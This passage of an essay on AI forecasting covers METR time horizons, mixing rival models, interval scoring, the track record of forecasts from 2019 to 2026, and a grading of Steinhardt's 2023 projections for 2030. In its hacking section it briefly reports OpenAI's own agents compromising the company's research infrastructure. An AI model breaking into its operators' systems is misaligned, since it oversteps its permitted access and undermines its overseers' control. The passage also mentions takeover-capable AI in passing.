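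Another likely reason is how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. This works best when a computer can check the answer, so it suits coding and mathematics much better than choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that in METR's newer tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

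No one seems to have replied directly to Naam, but OpenAI's data complicate his claim that real-world progress is slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours. Drawing a METR-style curve through the midpoints of the two groups gives a rough time horizon at both success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
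|---|---|---|
| Success on 2 to 4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4 to 8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the pace of the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The exact numbers are very uncertain because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% values lie far outside the lengths that OpenAI reported. Still, it makes sense that systems got much better at long tasks they used to fail without becoming reliable at short ones. Naam may therefore be right about reliability even if the people who extrapolate METR's chart are right about the length of tasks that systems can sometimes complete.

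Averages also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models. A forecast for "research tasks" in 2030 depends on the mix of tasks as well as on how good the systems become.

Growth in the index could also understate the growth of real-world effects. METR mentions evidence that this has sometimes happened among the limitations of its report on Anthropic, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also mentions the opposite worry, that the index covers only tasks with checkable answers.

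A 2030 range depends heavily on whether the gap is constant or growing. A constant gap of 33-fold amounts to five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 3.5 months. The forecaster can subtract it from the median and leave the width of the range unchanged. If the gap is growing, as Naam thinks, the uncertainty is about the slope, and the forecaster needs to project the gap as a separate trend.

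### Disagreement between forecasters

Some structural uncertainty shows up as disagreement between informed people. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for a broad distribution over when advanced AI will arrive in response to this disagreement. He says a narrow distribution treats equally informed people as very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, when in fact they do half the time. These people also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

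Ord adds that many of them have broad distributions already, even when people know them for a single date. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had these features:

- The mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then.
- The median was 2030.
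- The 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

These dates refer to different events, which weakens the argument. AI could match top experts at cognitive tasks some time before it doubled the rate of technological progress, since laboratories, factories and regulators would take time to respond. If so, the eight years between Kokotajlo's median and Ord's include the delay between the two events as well as disagreement about timing. A forecaster who treated all eight years as uncertainty about one event would make the range too wide.

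Surveys show how much wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right. The 69-year gap comes from the change of question and is much larger than the difference between Kokotajlo and Ord.

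This is partly a reason to discount the surveys and partly a reason for more humility. A single median from such a survey is weak evidence, because another wording might have moved it by decades. But people whose answers depend so heavily on the phrasing probably don't hold precise beliefs about the date, so a narrow distribution would overstate what they know.

Forecasts also change often, which supports Ord's case. He notes that the AI researchers' combined timeline became about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023, and that the average Metaculus forecast went from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how several forecasters moved their dates earlier again after METR's November report. Anyone who expects to make another large revision next year should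 already have a range wide enough to include it.

The argument is less useful for deciding exactly how wide the range should be. Forecasters who rely on the same charts can share an error, and the outcome could be one that none of them considered. Some forecasters also deserve more weight than others. Their past scores would help identify which ones, and show whether wide ranges have done better than narrow ones.

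A range of 3 to 100 years is also less vague than it sounds. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Kokotajlo's median implies about a 1 in 2 chance that his milestone is reached by 2030. Both are definite claims about the period Steinhardt's projection covers, and they call for different preparations.

### Mixing rival models

The practical way to include structural uncertainty is to write down several models of the future, give each one a weight, and mix them. The weight is the probability that the model is the right one, so the weights must add up to 100%. For three models and any value *x*,

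P(outcome below *x*) = *w*₁ × P₁(below *x*) + *w*₂ × P₂(below *x*) + *w*₃ × P₃(below *x*)

The sum reaches 50% at the median of the mixture, and 10% and 90% at the ends of its 80% range.

One example is the growth of the time horizon between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. The two trends below use the doubling times from *METR Time Horizons*, but the plateau and all the weights are only illustrative.

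| Model | Weight | Central growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fast trend, doubling every 3.5 months | 30% | 13,400-fold |
| Slow trend, doubling every 7 months | 50% | 116-fold |
| Plateau after one more doubling | 20% | 2-fold |

Each model also has its own uncertainty. Suppose the number of doublings in each model follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each trend and 0.5 for the plateau. The three curves then barely overlap, so we can find the percentiles almost by counting.

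The plateau takes up the lowest 20% of the probability, so its median, 2-fold growth, is the 10th percentile of the mixture. The mixture's median is 30 points into the slow trend's 50, which is that trend's own 60th percentile, at about 150-fold growth. The mixture's 90th percentile is about the fast trend's own 67th percentile, at about 21,000-fold growth.

| Forecast | Median | 80% range | Top divided by bottom |
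|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trend alone | 116-fold | 31-fold to 440-fold | 14 |
| Mixture | 150-fold | 2-fold to 21,000-fold | about 10,000 |

The median rises by less than a third, while the range becomes more than 700 times wider. About 92% of the variance in the number of doublings now comes from not knowing which model is right, and the rest comes from uncertainty within the models. Measuring the slow trend more precisely would hardly narrow the range, but evidence that ruled out the plateau or the fast trend would narrow it a great deal.

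The median does not move because half the weight is on the slow trend and the rest lies on both sides of it. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the slow trend to the fast one raises the median to about 1,100-fold. That value falls in the gap between the two trends and is unlikely under all three models. A forecaster should therefore try several sets of weights before publishing a median, and publish the weights with it.

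The forecaster should mix the probabilities, not the ranges. Taking weighted averages of the three lower ends and of the three upper ends, counted in doublings, would give an 80% range of about 68-fold to 680-fold. That is even narrower than the range for the slow trend alone, so the forecast would no longer reflect the disagreement. Ord suggests mixing different people's forecasts in the same way, and thinks combining the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra is a reasonable option.

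Choosing the weights is a matter of judgement, and leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero. Forecasters can check their weights against the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), which describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats all four as plausible. In the first, AI in 2030 is not much better than today's, and in the last, it matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities. To turn the scenarios into a range, a forecaster has to decide how likely each one is, and should be able to explain giving any of them no weight.

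### The case for planning around early dates

Some people accept the broad distribution and still think that most of us should plan for the early part of it. If advanced AI arrives soon, governments and companies will be at their least prepared and will have little time to correct mistakes. Work on safety and governance is also likely to be more neglected now than later, so each extra person achieves more. Ord accepts both reasons, and thinks that governments, civil society and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival than the raw probabilities alone would justify. Mowshowitz puts it more strongly in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He says a plan is not good if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without the crucial events.

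The argument for acting early is strong for people who have done nothing yet. It is weaker for those who already work on AI risk, many of whom, in Ord's view, have prepared heavily for early dates and may even be betting on them. A project that takes five years, such as a book or a new research field, would lose only about a fifth of its expected value under Ord's probabilities, but at least half under Kokotajlo's. The argument rests on the stakes and on how neglected the work is, so it is no reason to move the median or cut off the later part of the range.

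## Have forecasters' ranges been wide enough?

Coverage alone can't answer this, because it takes no account of sharpness. The *interval score*, which Winkler introduced in 1972, combines the two. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, use it to grade the numerical forecasts of AI systems. For an 80% range,

score = width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the outcome misses the range

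Lower scores are better. If the outcome falls inside the range, the distance is zero and the score is the width of the range. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the range, so it is 4 for a 50% range, 10 for an 80% range and 20 for a 90% range.

With this multiplier, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the top of her 80% range by one unit. This always adds 1 to her score, and subtracts 10 if the outcome lies above the new top. Raising the top therefore lowers her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%, so she should stop at her 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, she should set the bottom of the range at her 10th percentile.

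Qin and Andriushchenko first take logarithms of quantities that vary by factors of ten, because otherwise the questions with the largest numbers would dominate the average. Counting in doublings has the same effect. For growth in the time horizon from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, a forecaster who believed only in the slow trend had an 80% range of 31-fold to 440-fold, a width of 3.8 doublings. The mixture of three models had a range of 2-fold to 21,000-fold, a width of 13.4 doublings.

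| Actual growth | Score of the narrow range | Score of the wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 116-fold | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| 13,400-fold | 53.2 | 13.4 |

If the slow trend holds, the wide range scores about 10 points worse than the narrow one. If the fast trend holds, the outcome is 4.9 doublings above the top of the narrow range, and the wide range scores about 40 points better. The two ranges score the same when the outcome misses the narrow one by just under one doubling, so the wide range scores better if growth is above about 850-fold or below about 16-fold. A forecaster who accepts the mixture's weights would expect growth outside those limits about half the time.

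### Narrow ranges and misplaced medians

Coverage can be low because the ranges are too narrow or because the medians are consistently too high or too low. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give 80% ranges that contain only 60% of outcomes. Anna's medians are right on average, but her ranges are about a third too narrow, so 20% of outcomes fall above them and 20% fall below. Ben's ranges have the right width, but his medians are one standard deviation too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, 39% of outcomes fall above his ranges and only 1% fall below.

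Anna should make her ranges about 50% wider. Ben could also reach 80% coverage by making his about 44% wider, but nearly all of his misses would still be outcomes above the range. He would do better to raise his medians and keep his ranges the same width.

The *percentile rank* of an outcome is the percentile of the forecaster's distribution at which the outcome fell. These ranks help separate the two faults. With good calibration, the ranks of many outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 100. Ranges that are too narrow produce too many ranks near 0 and 100, and ranges that are too wide produce too many in the middle. Medians that are too low push the ranks towards 100, and a forecaster can have both faults at once.

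### Forecasts made between 2019 and 2022

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four *benchmarks* (standard sets of test problems) on 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt graded the first year in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, the forecasters expected 12.7% and the best system reached 50.3%, about the level they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions.

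Some of the narrowness came from the website, which limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 40% chance that his 90% range for MMLU would have contained the result without this limit. For MATH, he was about 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety, which had no such limit, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

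Luck also played a part, because the 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the forecast fell due. If it had come out a day later, the same forecasts would have looked far better.

Scores on a video recognition benchmark rose somewhat faster than the forecasters expected, while scores on a test of *robustness*, which measures how well a system copes with images altered to fool it, rose somewhat more slowly. Both results were within the range the forecasters considered plausible.

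Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second time. His results are reassuring about his medians but are much weaker evidence about his ranges, because we would also expect two outcomes near the middle if his ranges were far too wide.

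The best published test of percentile ranks comes from a larger tournament on Metaculus. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that had commissioned the forecasts in 2019, analysed the 69 questions out of 111 that had clear answers by June 2023. When it pooled all the questions, the ranks were close enough to even that a standard statistical test found no bias. The picture changed when it split them by subject:

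- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- They overestimated computing power and the number of papers that researchers would publish in various subfields.
- They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, by an amount that chance could explain.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled, so the pooled ranks made the forecasts look better than they were. Correcting all the forecasts for being too slow would have improved the benchmark forecasts but made the computing forecasts worse.

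Open Philanthropy also found evidence that forecasters' ranges were too narrow. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, four times as many outcomes should fall between those percentiles as below the 10th. This is consistent with the even ranks in the pooled data, because the test was not very sensitive. With 69 outcomes, the share of ranks below some value has to differ from the expected share by about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. A quarter of all outcomes could therefore have fallen below the 10th percentile, instead of a tenth, without a significant result.

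The overestimates may be weak evidence about AI, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines. The benchmark result has held up better. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including domain experts and *superforecasters*, who are generalists with a strong record on other questions. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

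| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome with a probability of 9% is not unusual on its own, but here all four forecasts were wrong in the same direction. The participants were too optimistic about carbon capture, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

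Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such a formula. The result still supports Steinhardt's case for first-order forecasts.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasters knew about these mistakes. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. They expected fast progress, and half predicted that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

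| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
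| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark medians were much more accurate than those of 2021. Two were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The larger errors were in forecasts about money and public opinion, where respondents had less data to extrapolate. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given a forecast of at most about $19 billion even starting from the correct figure for the end of 2024. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

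Epoch AI's comparison tests medians, not ranges. However, some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82, which suggests they gave little thought to the limits of what was possible.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 hard problems, according to a reader's comment below the article, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the median expert expected about two in 2026.

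LEAP's forecast of time horizons is a stronger example. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, which was METR's original estimate, and about 6.4 hours if it doubled every four. The experts' median may match the seven-month trend by coincidence, but the typical expert seems to have still been extending that older, slower trend.

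Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, describes a similar mistake in his own forecasts. In October 2026, he reported that the outcomes of three of his formal forecasts fell inside his ranges, and that two forecasts missed because they were much too slow (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but by his account the best score a year earlier was already 53%.

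The three successes are partly provisional because his forecasts of time horizons (6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9) and of AI companies' revenue ($225 billion) both run to the end of 2026. He thinks the revenue forecast may turn out too high. Five forecasts are also a very small sample. Even if his ranges were perfectly calibrated 80% ranges for unrelated quantities, three or fewer of the five outcomes would fall inside them about a quarter of the time.

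Todd's explanation for the misses is more useful than the count. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so a range covering both trends would have included the result. Todd also says he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who thinks this way will give a forecast a much longer upper tail when the starting score is low.

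Other forecasters have had similar experiences in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's mid-January predictions. By early March, her forecast for the 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In his view, the leaders of AI companies were the main group to predict faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off.

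### *AI 2027* and the acceleration of 2026

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the quantities it could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best result was 74.5%. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

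*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in August 2026. The group was grading its own predictions, but it published the individual predictions and results for 2025 so that others could check them. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and points out that it described the course its authors thought most likely, not their median. Their median dates were later than the scenario's, so they weren't necessarily too early just because events have run behind the scenario. The grading also can't show whether the authors' ranges were wide enough, because a scenario has no ranges.

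The same group's computer model does give ranges, and the acceleration at Anthropic fell outside them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's November estimate to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive and less than three months old, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large in November.

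That figure comes from the model with Kokotajlo's settings, which is not exactly his overall judgement. The outcome is also an estimate, and a true speed-up closer to the bottom of METR's range would be much less surprising. But the forecast covered such a short period that the error is hard to excuse. Lifland and colleagues treat the error as a sign that something in their model was wrong, and they discuss several possible causes without reaching a firm conclusion.

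Their date ranges have held up better so far. In August, the three authors gave the following dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
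| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In November, all three forecasters thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. If they are right, the automated coder will arrive near the early end of their August ranges and well before two of their three August medians. The surprise was large enough to move their medians, but the old ranges still look plausible.

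### Why the evidence is thinner than it looks

Counting the misses from all these surveys would exaggerate how much we know, because many of the outcomes share a cause. One new model can raise scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge in the same month. The probability that four outcomes all land above their medians by chance is 1 in 16 if they are unrelated, but 1 in 2 if they always move together.

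Suppose that every pair of outcomes has the same correlation *ρ*. The average of *n* such outcomes then contains as much information as the following number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

If the correlation between benchmarks is 0.5, five benchmarks give about as much information as 1.7 independent questions, and a hundred give just under 2. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are quite strongly correlated across models. Adding forecasters doesn't help, because the survey had 421 respondents but only one FrontierMath result to check forecasts against.

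The grade given to *AI 2027* depends on how its predictions are averaged. Seven of its 15 quantitative predictions for 2025 were about computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean rate of progress was 75% of the scenario's speed and the median was 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers to average within each subject first, which gives about 65%.

The surveys also cover one short period in which AI improved unusually fast. A forecaster who concluded that medians are always too low, and raised every one, would do badly if progress slowed in 2028. Forecasts of computing power, scientific papers and public concern erred in the other direction, which is another reason not to raise every median. For benchmark scores, there is a good case for a higher median and a longer upper tail. For broader social effects, the case is mostly for wider ranges in both directions.

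Hardly any of these tests cover a period as long as Steinhardt's seven years. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those for less than a year, but this is weak evidence about forecasts for 2030. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for lessons in older forecasts of ten years or more and found few. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so their hit rates can't show whether they were overconfident. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. Counting only full hits, its 48% hit rate would indicate good calibration if the predictions were made with 50% confidence, but severe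 overconfidence if they were made with 90%.

### Overconfidence on other questions

Disagreement among forecasters can sometimes show that their ranges are too narrow before anyone knows the answers. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and requested a 90% range for many of them. One question was what share of the participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would have beaten. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that at most half of the respondents could be right about this, whatever the answer, because their ranges were narrow and covered different values.

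The inference that respondents were overconfident is sound for the group. If no possible answer lies inside more than half of the ranges, at least half of them must miss, whereas 90% ranges should miss only a tenth of the time. On a single question this could be bad luck, since even well-calibrated people can occasionally all be wrong together. But Carlini says he saw the same overconfidence on every question, which bad luck can't explain. He cannot tell which respondents were overconfident, or whether they expected too much progress or too little, until the answers are known, and the first of those are due in 2027.

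The same check is useful for any group of experts who disagree. The three August forecasts from the AI Futures Project pass it. Their medians are more than two years apart, but any date between June 2027 and April 2030 would fall inside all three 80% ranges.

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow on many subjects, not only AI. Psychologists have long found in laboratory experiments that people's ranges for general-knowledge quantities, such as the length of a river, contain the true value far less often than they should. These questions are largely unrelated, so repeated misses on them are better evidence of a general habit than repeated misses on AI benchmarks. Steinhardt writes that most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. He credits practice for giving his 2022 forecast of the 2024 MATH score a wider upper tail than the forecast from the tournament's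 AI experts. His median was almost the same as theirs, at 80.7% against 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, so his range left half as much room below the maximum score of 100%.

AI systems give ranges that are too narrow, too. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the world's shortfall in silver supply in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before answering. The ranges from the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and those from the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, 61.5%. With 1,000 questions on many subjects, chance can't explain results so far below 90%.

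The models gave wider ranges where their central estimates were worse, but not wide enough. If the errors followed a bell curve around the middle of each range, Gemini's ranges would need to be about 30% wider to reach 90% coverage and DeepSeek's about 90% wider. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were fairly wide but contained only 68% of the answers, because many were centered too far from the correct value.

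Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, so current systems may have closed some of the gap. Coverage was also much lower for large quantities. For answers between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For answers above 100,000, most were below 65%, and several were below 50%. Many of the quantities in a 2030 projection are that large, including Steinhardt's 1.8 million years of work. If one of these models gives a 90% range for such a number, it is probably closer to a 50% or 60% range.

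## How has the 2023 projection for 2030 fared so far?

Nobody can grade Steinhardt's whole list until 2030, but as of late 2026 almost half the projection period has passed. In the table below, "already reached" means a system has met the claim. "On course" means a system would probably meet it by 2030 if recent progress continued. "Cannot yet be said" means the public evidence is missing or the claim has no clear test.

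| Forecast | Verdict in late 2026 | Fault in the forecast so far |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coding | On course | Too vague to score |
| Superhuman hacking | On course | Too vague to score |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Metaculus median: 2028) | Already reached | Median too late |
| Beats the median mathematician in a department on random journal theorems (50%) | Cannot yet be said | None |
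| 5 times the speed of human thought | Cannot yet be said | None |
| Training run of 10²⁸ FLOP | Cannot yet be said | None |
| Enough copies for 1.8 million years of work | Cannot yet be said | None |
| 2,500 years of learning in a day | Cannot yet be said | Too vague to score |
| Training on unfamiliar kinds of data | Cannot yet be said | Too vague to score |
| Assembles a scale-replica Ferrari by itself (40%) | Cannot yet be said | None |
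| Works for several days before needing correction | On course | Too vague to score exactly |
| Runs machine learning experiments under human direction | On course | Median probably too late |

None of these results shows that a range was too narrow. Steinhardt gave his own ranges only for speed and years of work, and there isn't enough public evidence to check either, so the part of the forecast he trusted least is still untested.

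### Coding and hacking

Steinhardt predicted "superhuman" coding without saying which tasks or which humans he meant, and whether current models qualify depends heavily on both. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than have a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The margin is striking, but the poll was small and the respondents build the product.

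OpenAI's figures for its agents' success rates are much less impressive. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents did badly at code for running finished models and succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. Because it is fast and always available, a system can be worth more to its user than an engineer even if it fails at most of the difficult work, but calling such a system superhuman would be an exaggeration.

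Some of the evidence on hacking comes from accidents. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its policy on dangerous abilities. It moved the model to more secure research environments. These abilities are well beyond those of the 2023 systems that Steinhardt started from, but the evidence doesn't show that Astra is better than the best human hackers.

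### Mathematics

When Steinhardt wrote his forecast in June 2023, Metaculus users gave 2028 as the median year for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, after about two years instead of five. Median forecasts were also too late for most of the mathematics benchmarks in the forecasting tournaments. Steinhardt quoted the Metaculus median without a range, so the early result doesn't show whether the forecasters' range was also too narrow.

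Research mathematics has since moved much faster than he projected. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that Alpöge had worked on it for six weeks with an internal version of the company's Claude model. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified the statement and the proof the next day.

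Alpöge and Claude divided the work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced" him near the end.

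The Lean proof of the result first ran to about 17 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to thezvi. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it.

Steinhardt's test, the contest with a university faculty on random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, was more modest, but nobody seems to have run it. Success on one famous problem, with a promising approach and an expert choosing the direction, is weak evidence about the success rate on random ones. But most of the faculty would be working outside their own field, so the standard is not especially high. A fair contest would need theorems published after the model's training, since the model might otherwise have memorized the proofs.

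GPT2030's chance of winning now looks much higher than the 50% he gave, but a win would not by itself show that 50% was wrong in 2023.

His reasoning about mathematics has also held up well. He expected it to be among the first fields to change because a computer can check the work and nobody has to wait for physical experiments. At the time, a researcher who posts as xuan accepted much of the forecast but not the superhuman abilities. She argued that transformers, the type of network behind these models, learn shortcuts to many-step problems instead of general methods. A proof checker makes this weakness less damaging, because a model can try many arguments and discard those that fail.

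### Speed, computing power and copies

Five times the speed of human thought is 2,500 tokens a minute, or about 42 a second. In April 2023, GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,641. For the forecast to come true, a leading model would have to become about five times as fast as GPT-4 was then.

The speed of a commercial service would not show whether Steinhardt's figure is right. His figure is for chips set up to produce as much total text as possible, and a company can make each copy of a model faster by accepting less total output. He also warned that a word from a model may represent less thought than a word from a person.

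Steady growth in training compute from GPT-3's level to Steinhardt's projected 10²⁸ FLOP over ten years would reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026. Developers now rarely disclose their totals, but if the leading companies have only kept pace with this projection, models reached their present level in mathematics with about a fortieth of the compute he projected for 2030. In that case, he could be right about compute growth but too cautious about what models can do with a given amount of compute.

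The figure of 1.8 million years of work depends on the same unknown total. It measures how much work the training chips could do, which may far exceed demand. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers used an average of 5.7 "agent-workdays" each per day, up from 0.5 in May. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running, so each researcher was using the equivalent of about two agents around the clock. Steinhardt estimated that the 2030 chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. At two agents per researcher, keeping them all busy would take about 750,000 researchers, so most of the demand would have to come from customers or from agents that start other agents.

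One of the forecast's figures was wrong. The post says an operator could run 360,000 agents at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's work in three days. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose projections Steinhardt cites, found the error. Under Steinhardt's rule, making each copy 25 times faster cuts the number of copies by a factor of 125, so 1.8 million copies become 14,400. The 360,000 figure was therefore 25 times too high, but the median for years of work doesn't depend on it.

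### Shared learning, new data and robots

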